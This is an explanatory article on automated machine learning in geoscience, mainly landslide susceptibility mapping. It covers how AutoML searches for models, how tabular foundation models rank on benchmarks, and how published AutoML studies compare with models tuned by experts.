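# Automated machine learning and the need for domain experts in scientific modelling

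## What do experts do in scientific modelling, and what can be automated?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, such as the sites of past landslides, and applies it to new cases. Someone has to decide which examples to use, what to measure about them, which type of model to train and how to tell whether it works. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software takes over some of these decisions, using automatic search to choose the model, its settings and often how the data is processed.

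Scientific modelling normally involves two kinds of expertise, though some people have both. A domain expert, such as a geologist, hydrologist or physician, knows the subject of the model. A machine-learning expert knows how to build and tune predictive models on any subject. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is meant to save hours of work and reduce the need for machine-learning expertise, which is scarce. However, the resulting model may predict less well than one built with expert guidance, and it may learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

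### Three ways to make a landslide map

A landslide susceptibility map shows how prone each piece of ground is to landslides. In *Spatial machine learning modelling reveals that soil indicators and tree type*, a study of a storm in Norway, Rüther, Haualand and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of assessing susceptibility. The same division applies to scientific models in general.

In an expert-weighted (or knowledge-driven) model, people who know the terrain set the rules. *A benchmark dataset and workflow for landslide susceptibility zonation* (Alvioli, Loche and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to a 1972 study in California, in which a geologist graded slopes by whether he expected them to fail. Later versions calculate a score such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, where each $x$ is a property of the ground and experts choose the weights $w$. Norway's current national map is another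 example. Experts chose its thresholds for slope, curvature and upstream catchment area, and landslide records are used only to check the result.

A physics-based model of slope stability simulates how water soaks into the soil and builds up pressure in the pores, then computes whether the slope still holds. Simple versions leave out too much of this process, and detailed ones need soil and water data that often do not exist.

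A data-driven model infers the rule from records of past landslides, assuming that the conditions that led to landslides before will do so again. Machine learning is now the most widely used data-driven approach to landslide mapping, according to *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026). AutoML automates how data-driven models are built.

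### The basic terms

A landslide model is trained on an inventory, which is a list or map of known landslides, and on map layers that cover the whole area, such as slope angle, rock type and rainfall. Each training example is a point on the ground. Its features are the values of the layers at that point, and its label is "landslide" or "no landslide". During training, the computer adjusts the model until its output fits the labels. The model can then give every cell of the map a score between 0 and 1.

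A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. A pipeline is the sequence of steps from raw data to prediction, including data cleaning, features, model and settings. The modeller chooses between candidate pipelines by comparing their validation scores, which measure performance on data kept out of training. The chosen pipeline's validation score tends to overstate its performance on new data, because the pipeline was picked for scoring well on the validation data. An unbiased estimate therefore requires a test score, measured on data used for neither training nor choosing the pipeline.

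Three metrics are very common. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly picked landslide point above a randomly picked no-landslide point, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of predicted landslides that are real) and $R$ is recall (the share of real landslides that the model finds). R², used for quantities such as groundwater depth, is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for.

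### The decisions, in order

*Evolution of Data-driven Single- and Multi-Hazard Susceptibility Mapping* (2025), a review, finds no standardisation in either the process of making such maps or the outcome. The table lists the decisions a team has to make. Its last column covers classic AutoML, which searches a fixed set of pipelines, but not newer AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code. The middle column is a judgement, and people could reasonably disagree with some of the rows.

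| Decision | Whose knowledge it needs | What classic AutoML does |
|---|---|---|
| The question the model should answer | Domain expert | Nothing |
| Which records count as landslides | Domain expert | Nothing |
| Where the "no landslide" points come from | Both | Nothing |
| Features | Both | Transforms and drops the columns it gets |
| Type of model | Machine-learning expert | Chooses |
| Hyperparameters | Machine-learning expert | Chooses |
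| Metric | Both | Follows the user or a default |
| Validation | Both | Follows the user or a default |
| How people may use the map | Domain expert | Nothing |

The Norwegian study shows what these decisions involve. Rüther and colleagues wanted to know which conditions led to shallow landslides during Hans, a storm that hit southern Norway in August 2023. Earlier work had found that models predict best when the landslide examples are points scattered over the whole scar. Because they were looking for the cause, Rüther and colleagues instead used the point where the ground first gave way in each landslide. This choice probably meant a lower score, and the reason for it only makes sense to somebody who knows how landslides work.

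The team next mapped the storm's landslides, mainly by looking for lost vegetation in satellite images, and found 648. Norway's crowd-sourced database held only 263. In the database, 61.6% of the landslides lay within 50 metres of a road, compared with 25.9% on the new map, so a model trained on the database would have partly learned where the roads are. The team then re-examined the mapped landslides and excluded debris floods, which start with riverbed erosion rather than slope failure, leaving 571 starting points.

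The "no landslide" points are harder to choose because inventories record only where landslides have occurred. Dornik, Drăguţ and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sampling design on landslide susceptibility modeling in lithologically heterogeneous areas*, call such points pseudo-absences, because a spot with no recorded landslide may be stable, may have a landslide hidden under forest, or may slide in the future. Random sampling also includes floodplains, so a model can score well just by learning that flat ground does not slide. To make the model's task harder, the Norwegian team drew 571,000 random points within the range of elevation, slope and relative rainfall found at the landslides, kept the 5,710 that most resembled landslide points on those three measures, and picked 571 of them at random.

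This choice can affect both a model's AUC and the map it produces. When Dornik and colleagues sampled and modelled each rock unit separately, AUC rose from 0.82 for a whole Romanian study area to 0.91 in one of its units, though in one Japanese unit it fell from 0.91 to 0.87. *Improving Landslide Susceptibility Assessment Through Non-Landslide Sampling Strategies* (2025) compared six ways of choosing the non-landslide points for a Chinese county, using the same 333 landslides and the same type of model each time. AUC hardly changed (0.970 to 0.988), but the share of the county in the highest danger class ranged from 3.28% to 6.24%, which is a large difference for a planner and barely shows in the AUC.

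Choosing features takes both domain and statistical knowledge. The Norwegian team used geology to group 121 rock types into five classes by how easily each rock weathers. It followed ordinary statistical practice in leaving out a ruggedness index that nearly duplicated slope. It also dropped land use, which would have looked very informative because farmland contained 119 landslide points and only seven comparison points. The team judged seven points too few to rely on. An automated search that ranks features by their effect on the model's score would quite likely have kept land use. Some of the work of choosing features is now moving to software too. *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026) tests whether Google's AlphaEarth, which supplies 64 ready-made numbers for each map cell, can replace hand-picked landslide factors.

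The team used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and added a term for location. To set the hyperparameters, the team chose a few values for each of four settings and had the computer try all 54 combinations. This is already a small automatic search, and AutoML extends it to the type of model and to data processing.

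The right metric depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Missing a landslide above a village is worse than a false alarm on an empty hillside, but AUC gives every pair of points equal weight. The right validation method depends on where people will apply the model. Rüther and colleagues split the same data in four ways. With a random split, the model with the location term reached a test AUC of 0.90. When the test points came from large separate blocks of land, the same type of model reached only 0.57, barely better than guessing. The random split mostly measures how well the model fills gaps between known landslides, while the large-block split comes closer to measuring how well it predicts landslides in a district with no records. The team preferred a compromise with smaller blocks, which gave an AUC of 0.77.

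It then did not publish a susceptibility map, because a model built on one storm's rainfall provides too little information about the next storm. That conclusion does not follow from the scores.

A larger experiment suggests that the choice of model may be among the less important decisions. Alvioli and colleagues gave 11 groups of landslide researchers the same data on 7,360 slopes in central Italy and let them work as they liked. The groups used different types of model, features, validation and performance measures. In a second round, the organisers prescribed how to handle the data, training and validation but left the method open, and the AUC values were rather similar. Maps that one group made with different methods also tended to resemble each other. The experiment covered only one region, and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) still varied more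 than the AUC. Even so, much of the difference between landslide models seems to come from decisions outside the part that AutoML searches.

### Which expert does AutoML replace?

Automated machine learning mostly replaces the work of the machine-learning expert. Esri's *Automated Machine Learning (AutoML)*, a product page from the maker of the mapping software ArcGIS, describes the "non-ML expert" as an analyst who is a domain expert, and says organisations may need to hire fewer machine-learning experts. The analyst defines the problem and collects the data, and the software does nearly everything else.

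Esri counts data cleaning and feature engineering (creating new features from raw data) among the steps that the analyst need not understand deeply. But in the Norwegian study, cleaning meant telling a debris flow from a debris flood, and feature engineering meant knowing which rocks weather fast. Software that handles missing values and rescales columns does neither. Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 100 works in *AutoML to advance Earth Observation*. They credit AutoML with reducing the need for machine-learning expertise, but warn that it also removes the domain knowledge that helps a model perform well in new conditions. They add that domain experts can point out which groups of cases a model is likely to get wrong.

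Other writing leaves the word "expert" vague. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automated Machine Learning-Based Landslide Susceptibility Mapping for the Three Gorges Reservoir Area* that conventional machine learning is often "beyond nonexperts". A geologist with thirty years of experience could be a nonexpert in machine learning. So a finding that AutoML matches "experts" may mean only that it tuned a model as well as a machine-learning expert would, using labels and features that a domain expert had already prepared.

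A loss of precision is also easier to detect than a loss of judgement. Researchers can measure a loss of precision by testing the automated model and an expert baseline (a model that people designed or tuned) on the same data, but a loss of judgement may not affect the score. In *Exploring discrepancies between quantitative validation results and the geomorphic plausibility*, Steger, Brenning and colleagues (2016) examined this kind of mismatch between how well a model predicts and whether its map makes sense as a description of the terrain.

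### Why geoscience is a hard case

Machine learning has succeeded fastest where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, as in online advertising. *70 Years of Machine Learning in Geoscience in Review* (Dramsch, 2020) describes the opposite conditions in geoscience, where data are sparse, noisy and expensive, and a wrong decision can lead to a useless well or a misjudged hazard. It attributes most of machine learning's successes there to close work with subject experts.

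The labels are few, partly because the events that matter most are rare, and each label is an interpretation. *Impact of mapping errors on the reliability of landslide hazard maps* (Ardizzone, Cardinali and colleagues, 2002) compared three landslide maps of one Italian river basin, each made by a separate team of geomorphologists (specialists in landforms). Between any two maps, 55–65% of the landslide deposits differed in position, and the mismatch across all three exceeded 80%. Experience seems to help. *Expert knowledge in enhancing quality of landslide inventory maps* (Jagodnik, Santangelo and colleagues, 2025) found that a young researcher mapping alone in Croatia had missed many old and large landslides that a team of three later mapped. The team also had newer elevation data, so experience explains only part of the gap.

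Experts agree even less about what lies below the surface. *What do you think this is?* (Bond, Gibbs and colleagues, 2007) studied how geoscientists interpret a seismic image, a picture of buried rock layers made from reflected sound waves. The image came from a known geological model, so there was a right answer. Of 412 interpretations, 21% identified the correct tectonic setting and 23% picked out the three main faults, according to AAPG Explorer's *Interpretation skills hone with experience*. The participants ranged from undergraduates to professionals with more than 15 years of experience. These results are a reason not to simply trust experts, and they also mean that a model trained on one interpreter's labels learns that interpreter's mistakes.

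Sampling is uneven too, and conditions below the surface are hard to observe. In the Norwegian data, hourly rainfall is more reliable at low elevations, where there are more gauges. Soil thickness, which matters greatly for shallow landslides, is recorded in only three classes: bare rock, under half a metre, and over half a metre. Karpatne, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning for the Geosciences*, describe two further statistical difficulties. Many common methods assume that examples are independent, but nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation). The relationships between variables also change with rock, climate and vegetation, so a model that works in one region may fail in the next.

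Wąsala and colleagues argue that two assumptions of AutoML often fail for data about the Earth. The first is that the labels are good enough to guide the search towards better models. The second is that a high score on the labelled data predicts good performance in use, even though people routinely apply such models to regions, seasons and sensors that the data never covered. A classic AutoML system optimises using the labels and validation it is given, whereas a domain expert who doubts either assumption can change them.

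## How does automated machine learning choose a model?

AutoML software trains many candidate pipelines, scores each one on validation data, and keeps the best one or a combination of the best few. Wąsala and colleagues divide an AutoML system into three parts. The search space is the set of pipelines the software may try. The search strategy picks the next candidate. The evaluation strategy scores that candidate, and the search strategy can use the score to make its next pick.

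The search cannot return a pipeline outside the search space. Developers usually base the space on pipelines that people have built by hand, so the software already contains some expert knowledge. A wider space may contain a better and less familiar pipeline, but it takes longer to search, and the search is more likely to get stuck on a mediocre one.

### The problem as a formula

Researchers used to treat choosing a type of model and tuning its hyperparameters as separate problems. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, which formally appeared in 2013, merged them into the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

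$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, and $A^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th algorithm. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of its allowed hyperparameter settings, and $\lambda$ is one such setting. The data is split $K$ times, and split $i$ has a training part $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ and a validation part $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the validation part after training on the training part. "Argmin" means the choice of algorithm and setting that makes the average loss smallest, and the stars mark that choice. The splits usually come from K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into $K$ equal parts (folds) and uses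 each fold once for validation.

Thornton and colleagues solved this by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. The other hyperparameters form a tree below it, because a setting such as the depth of a random forest does not apply to logistic regression. Their tool, Auto-WEKA, searched 39 classification algorithms together with methods for selecting features. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than standard ways of choosing and tuning a model.

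The following example uses invented numbers to compare three candidate models on a table of landslide points. Two are random forests, which average many decision trees; one uses shallow trees and the other deep trees. The third is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The loss is the share of validation points that the model gets wrong, measured on three random folds.

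| Candidate | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow forest | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Deep forest | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The software chooses the shallow forest. If it had used only the first fold, it would have chosen the deep forest by a wide margin. The shallow forest's margin of 0.01 is small compared with how much each forest's loss varies between folds, so the result is partly luck. Drawing the folds by region instead of at random could also change which forest is chosen.

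### Deciding what to try next

With three candidates, the software can simply try them all. Real search spaces are far too large for that.

Random search draws candidates at random from the space. This is usually more efficient than trying every combination on a grid, which is what the Norwegian landslide team did. A grid of 54 combinations over four settings covers only two or three values of each setting, while 54 random draws cover up to 54. The wider coverage helps if only one or two settings matter much. Wąsala and colleagues call random search a strong baseline, and a good option when evaluating each candidate takes little computation.

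Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next candidate, in a loop:

1. Evaluate a few candidates.
2. Fit a surrogate, which is a quick statistical model that predicts the loss of any untried candidate and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use an acquisition function to calculate how useful it would be to try each candidate, and evaluate the one with the highest value.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate, and repeat until time runs out.

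Auto-WEKA's acquisition function is expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0)]$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the unknown loss of candidate $\lambda$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lowest loss is the shallow forest's 0.22. The surrogate predicts a loss of 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.005 for one untried candidate, and 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.04 for another. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvements are about 0.0100 and 0.0115. Auto-WEKA therefore tries the second candidate next, even though its predicted loss is worse than the current best, because it has a fair chance of being much better.

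A surrogate can be wrong, so SMAC, one of Auto-WEKA's two search methods, picks every second candidate at random. Some systems also start from settings that worked well on similar datasets, and an expert's beliefs about good settings can be used to guide the search in a similar way.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of pipelines. In each generation, it makes new pipelines by combining parts of two good ones (crossover) or by changing a part at random (mutation). For example, it might combine one pipeline's feature selection with another's random forest. Evolutionary search suits pipelines whose structure varies, but it requires many evaluations. In some newer systems, a language model proposes the candidate pipelines.

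### Dropping weak candidates early

The software can also save time by not fully evaluating bad candidates. In SMAC, a challenger has to beat the current best on one fold, then on the average of two folds, and so on. If the shallow forest is the current best, logistic regression is rejected after the first fold, with 0.23 against 0.20. The deep forest passes the first fold but fails on the average of the first two, with 0.225 against 0.22. The software has trained three models instead of six for the two challengers.

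This can eliminate the better candidate. If the software had tried the deep forest first and scored it only on the first fold, it would have discarded the shallow forest for scoring worse on that fold. Hyperband, a related method, gives many candidates a short training run or a small part of the data, then gives more training or data only to the promising ones. Wąsala and colleagues warn that such shortcuts make scores less reliable, which matters particularly for data about the Earth.

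### Searching for a neural network

Neural architecture search applies the same approach to the design of a neural network, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Researchers mostly use it for images. One version trains many complete networks and compares them, which takes a lot of computation. Another trains a single large network (a supernet) that contains all the options. In the gradient-based form, each option has a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network, and the software then keeps the options with the highest weights.

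A supernet takes less computing but more memory. Its estimates can also be unreliable, since a design that works well inside the shared network may do worse when trained alone. A broad search also needs many labelled examples to tell good designs from bad ones. Labelled satellite images are often scarce, so people often limit the search to minor changes in a known network.

### Combining models

Many AutoML systems return an ensemble of models instead of the single best-scoring model, because averaging their predictions cancels out some of their individual errors. Bagging trains the same type of model several times on different parts of the data and averages the predictions. In one common form, the software trains eight models, leaving out a different eighth of the rows each time, and scores each model on the rows it was not trained on.

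Stacking feeds the predictions of several models into a combining model, which learns how much weight to give each one. The first models must make these predictions for rows they did not train on. Otherwise the combining model would give the most weight to whichever model had best memorised its training data.

The well-known systems differ in how they search and in what they return. The table follows the description by Wąsala and colleagues.

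| System | How it finds models | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn | Bayesian optimisation of whole pipelines | A voting ensemble, built by repeatedly adding the pipeline that helps most |
| H2O AutoML | Random search | A stacked ensemble |
| AutoGluon | Trains a set of models, with optional tuning of each | Several stacked layers of bagged models |
| TPOT | Evolutionary search over tree-shaped pipelines | One pipeline that balances accuracy and complexity |
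| FLAML | Tunes single models, without data processing | One model |

The choice of AutoML system matters more for some datasets than for others. In *AMLB* (2022), an older benchmark of AutoML systems, the average loss on the "vehicle" dataset ranged from 0.312 for AutoGluon to 0.438 for FLAML, with H2O AutoML and Auto-sklearn in between. On the "jannis" dataset, the average losses of the same four systems were all between 0.648 and 0.671.

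### Predicting without a search

By 2025, gradient-boosted trees, the method the Norwegian team used, had dominated tabular data for 20 years. That year, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, that could replace them on small tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, usually on a very large number of artificial tables. The user gives it a new table with some labels missing, and it fills them in without training on that table or searching for settings.

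Neuralk-AI (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, explains how this works. To make one artificial table, a program draws a random network of cause and effect, in which each variable is a noisy function of the variables that cause it. It then takes some variables as features and one as the label. The neural network gets the table with the labels of some rows hidden and has to predict them. After enough tables, it approximates this quantity:

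$$p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, D) = \int p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

$D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x^{*}$ is the new row, $y^{*}$ is its unknown label, and $\phi$ is one possible process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by how probable it is given the labelled rows. Calculating this exactly is impossible for any realistic set of processes, but the trained network approximates it in one pass. (In practice the software often averages several passes, with the columns in a different order each time.)

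The approach works to the extent that the real table resembles the artificial ones. Neuralk-AI, which makes the Seldon models, tested this with tables designed to be difficult. In one, the label depended on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no columns were "yes", with 5% of the labels flipped. Seldon reached the best possible accuracy, 95.4%, but Kumo-Tabular, one of the strongest models on general benchmarks, reached only 67.4%. A rule like this is unlikely in geology, but the result shows that a model with a high average rank can still fail badly on a particular kind of table.

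Dataset size is no longer much of an obstacle. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that the first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features, while the current one can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. The Norwegian landslide table, with 1,142 points, would fit easily.

### How the methods rank

The main public comparison is *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built from 51 real datasets. They chose these by hand from 1,053 candidates, rejecting many as duplicates or unrealistic tasks. For most types of model, they tested the default settings and 200 random configurations. They also ran AutoGluon for up to four hours per dataset to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve.

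TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system that comes from chess. As *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, the predicted chance that method $m$ beats method $j$ depends on the difference between their ratings $R_m$ and $R_j$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_m)/400}}$$

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition, and a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. The ratings depend on which other methods are in the comparison, so ratings from different dates do not match exactly.

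In the first results, from 2025, tuning and ensembling mattered a lot. The three highest-ranked models were two neural networks and LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree method. Each was an ensemble of configurations, and as single tuned models all three would have ranked below CatBoost, which came fourth. Foundation models led on small datasets, but the version of TabPFN available then could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets.

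By September 2026, foundation models were ahead on the whole benchmark. These are some of the results that Prior Labs published with TabPFN-3.5:

| Method | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |
| AutoGluon 1.6, non-commercial version | 1786 | 14 seconds |
| TabFM | 1780 | 17 seconds |
| AutoGluon 1.6, standard "extreme" version | 1737 | 12 seconds |
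| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 417 seconds |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 2.0 seconds |

*Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) announced TabFM, Google's foundation model, in June. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 has about a 93% chance of beating a tuned LightGBM ensemble on a given dataset, but only about a 61% chance of beating the better AutoGluon version. The uncertainty ranges of TabPFN-3.5 and that AutoGluon version overlap. The training times are only a rough guide, because they don't all come from the same measurements.

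The lead has changed since then. Neuralk-AI reports that on the leaderboard of 16 November 2026, the model LimiX-2-1016 was first and Kumo-Tabular second. The top twelve entries all used default settings. That view of the leaderboard leaves out AutoML systems, so it does not show how the newest foundation models compare with AutoGluon.

The two approaches are becoming less distinct anyway. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes describe a system built mainly around foundation models, combined with a tree-based model. On a reduced form of TabArena, AutoGluon 1.4 scored 1516 and took 8,869 seconds to train. Version 1.6 scored 1745 in 137 seconds, or 1821 in 159 seconds with TabPFN-3, which needs a licence for commercial use. The leading system in this comparison now gets better results with much less computing, mostly by combining models that others have already trained.

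There are two reasons for caution about these rankings. TabArena's maintainers include developers of AutoGluon and TabPFN, which are among the leading entries, and Prior Labs now supports AutoGluon's development. The code and results are public, which reduces this concern. The larger problem for science is that TabArena includes only tasks for which a random split is appropriate, which excludes tasks such as mapping landslides in a new district.

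Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, tested harder cases on 142 datasets. Some had temporal splits, which test a model on later data than it trained on. Others had grouped splits, which test it on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. In June 2026, the foundation models they tested were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional models beat them on larger tables and on grouped data. The gap has since narrowed. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on a reduced version of the benchmark, though tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on grouped and temporal data. Prior Labs' procedure for grouped data differed slightly from the benchmark's.

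### What the user still supplies

A foundation model removes most of the search, but the user still has to supply the table, the target (the column to predict), the metric and the split, as with any other AutoML system.

TabArena's datasets come with the table and target already fixed, so its rankings don't measure how well software would have built those datasets. In the landslide study, that step was much of the work. Wąsala and colleagues add that masking clouds in satellite images and dividing data properly by place and time are hard to automate.

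Users of an AutoML system often have to make only one modelling choice, the metric, and the software will optimise whichever metric they choose.

Purucker and colleagues illustrate the choice of split with two analysts who have the same bank transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can use a random split. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so she has to test on later data than she trains on. The split can also change which model looks best. The team ranked models on two grouped datasets under both a random split and the appropriate one. The rank correlation between the two splits was only 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, where 1 would mean the same order.

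AutoGluon 1.6 lets the user declare that the rows belong to groups or follow a time order, and it then keeps to that structure in every internal validation split. For a landslide table, the groups could be valleys or districts. But the table does not show whether someone plans to use the map in a district with no records, so the user has to know that and set the option.

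## How accurate are automated models in geoscience compared with models tuned by people?

In published comparisons, the automated model usually scores slightly higher than the best alternative. However, most of the alternatives were weak: standard algorithms on default settings, algorithms tuned by another automatic search, or models that other researchers had tested on different data. These results therefore do not show that AutoML can match good expert work.

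Five papers from 2021 to 2024 give scores for both automated models and models tuned by people. Ma and colleagues mapped landslide susceptibility around the Three Gorges Reservoir in China. Bruzón, Arrogante-Funes and colleagues (2021), in *Landslide Susceptibility Assessment Using an AutoML Framework*, did the same for part of the Mexican state of Guerrero. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Models for Slope Stability Classification of Circular Mode Failure*, predicted whether a slope would hold or slide along a curved surface.

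The other two papers are about oil. Mubarak and Koeshidayatullah (2023), in *Hierarchical automated machine learning (AutoML) for advanced unconventional reservoir characterization*, estimated rock properties in Canada's Athabasca oil sands from well logs, which are measurements taken down a borehole. Nikitin, Revin and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid and Automated Machine Learning Approaches for Oil Fields Development*, studied Volve, a field in the North Sea, where they looked for oil reservoirs in seismic images and forecast oil production.

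The table sets each automated model against its highest-scoring rival.

| Task | Data | Automated model | Best rival | Automated vs rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gorges landslides (Ma and colleagues) | 290 landslides, 11 factors | Stacked ensemble | Support vector machine, tuned by another automatic search | AUC 0.954 vs 0.931 |
| Slope stability (Ma and colleagues) | 627 slopes, 6 features; random 80/20 split | H2O AutoML: stacked ensemble | Support vector machine from an earlier paper, on other data | AUC 0.970 vs 0.967 |
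| Guerrero landslides (Bruzón and colleagues) | 518 landslides, 26,021 map cells; ten-fold cross-validation | PyCaret: extra trees | Published models of other areas | AUC 0.983 vs at most 0.958 |
| Shale volume, Athabasca (Mubarak and Koeshidayatullah) | Logs from about 2,000 wells; 80/20 split | H2O AutoML: gradient boosting | Gradient boosting, default settings | Adjusted R² 0.788 vs 0.762 |
| Porosity, Athabasca | Same wells and split | H2O AutoML: random forest | Random forest, default settings | Adjusted R² 0.805 vs 0.778 |
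| Bitumen content, Athabasca | Same wells, far fewer samples | H2O AutoML: gradient boosting | Gradient boosting, default settings | Adjusted R² 0.673 vs 0.679 |
| Rock type, Athabasca | Same wells and split | H2O AutoML: gradient boosting | Gradient boosting, default settings | F1 0.98 vs 0.84 |
| Reservoir detection, Volve (Nikitin and colleagues) | 450 seismic images; validation scores only | FEDOT: neural architecture search | Neural network built by an expert | Accuracy 0.954 vs 0.858 |
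| Oil production, Volve | 5 wells, 100-day forecasts | FEDOT: hybrid of physics and machine learning | Random forest | Lower error in 2 wells, higher in 3 |

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Extra trees is a variant of the random forest that picks the split points in its trees at random. Adjusted R² is R² with a small penalty for each extra input. PyCaret trains and ranks a list of standard algorithms, while FEDOT uses evolutionary search.

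The automated model did better in seven of the nine rows and worse in the other two. In two of those seven, slope stability and Guerrero, the competing model's score comes from different data, so only five of the seven compare the models on the same data.

### How much the choice of model matters

Some of the margins are too small to mean much. The test set in the slope-stability study had 125 slopes. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.970 on that many cases has a standard error of about 0.016, which is five times the lead of 0.003. The five best models from the same H2O search had AUCs between 0.960 and 0.970, so they are hard to tell apart too.

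The gaps between good and bad types of model are much larger. Bruzón and colleagues compared 16 algorithms on the same map cells. Extra trees and random forest had the highest AUCs, at 0.983 and 0.980, while logistic regression had 0.792 and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, had 0.756. Some of these differences may be inflated, because each landslide covered about 26 cells on average and ordinary cross-validation can put neighbouring cells in both training and test data, which favours flexible models that can overfit to particular locations. For bitumen content in the Athabasca wells, linear regression had an adjusted R² of 0.011, compared with 0.679 for gradient boosting on default settings.

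The most dependable benefit of AutoML in these studies is keeping the user from settling on a poor type of model. That helps a lot if a geologist would otherwise have used logistic regression, but much less if they already know that tree ensembles tend to do well on tables like these. In Guerrero, going straight to a random forest would have lowered the AUC by 0.003.

As with the choice of "no landslide" points in the Chinese county, models with nearly equal scores can produce very different maps. The four best Guerrero models had AUCs between 0.977 and 0.983, but the share of the study area they placed in the lowest danger class ranged from 56.6% to 87.6%. Part of this difference may arise because Bruzón and colleagues set the class limits with a method that adapts to the values on each map.

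The slope-stability errors show the same problem. The top-ranked ensemble and the third-ranked random forest each misjudged 12 of the 125 test slopes, but the ensemble called 10 failing slopes stable, while the random forest called only 2 failing slopes stable. An engineer mainly concerned about missed failures might well prefer the random forest, but could also move the ensemble's cut-off between "stable" and "failing".

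### Who was on the human side

None of the five papers compared AutoML with the best model a domain expert could build. One compared it with an expert-built neural network and a physics-based model, one with standard algorithms on default settings, and one mostly with algorithms that an automatic search had tuned. The other two relied on scores from earlier publications.

The abstract of the Athabasca study describes the competing models as "manually fine-tuned", but Mubarak and Koeshidayatullah explain in the paper that they ran them with default parameters to avoid tuning. The study therefore compares automatic tuning with no tuning. Even so, the automated model improved adjusted R² by less than three percentage points for shale volume and porosity. The abstract's larger figure of 5–10% fits only the comparison with linear regression.

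The one large gain in that study, from 0.84 to 0.98 for rock type, is the hardest to interpret. Both models were gradient-boosted trees with the same inputs, so the difference probably reflects how badly the default settings suited the task. The Alberta Geological Survey had identified rock types in 750 wells with the help of core samples, then filled in the rest with equations based mainly on shale volume and porosity. Estimates of those two quantities were among the model's inputs, so to some extent it only had to recover the equations.

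Mubarak and Koeshidayatullah made the comparison somewhat fairer by leaving out H2O's stacked ensembles. They also limited the search to ten models and 400 seconds. Every competing model except linear and logistic regression was a gradient-boosting model or a random forest, and H2O searches both types. A search that includes a competing model's algorithm should normally find settings at least as good as the defaults, so a win for H2O is the expected result unless the search is too short or the validation data is misleading.

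In the Three Gorges study, much of the supposedly human tuning was also automated. Five of the nine competing models were support vector machines. A person chose that type of model, but a program set its hyperparameters. Four of the programs used search methods inspired by nature, such as one that imitates foraging bees, and the fifth used a grid search. These five models scored between 0.920 and 0.931, so changing the search method made little difference.

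Ma and colleagues got a further 0.023 from AutoML's stacked ensemble. None of the models listed for comparison combined different types of model, so stacking may account for much of that gain. The result supports a wide search with stacking over a narrow search without it. It is weaker evidence about the value of human judgement, because people had little to do with tuning either the ensemble or the models it was compared with.

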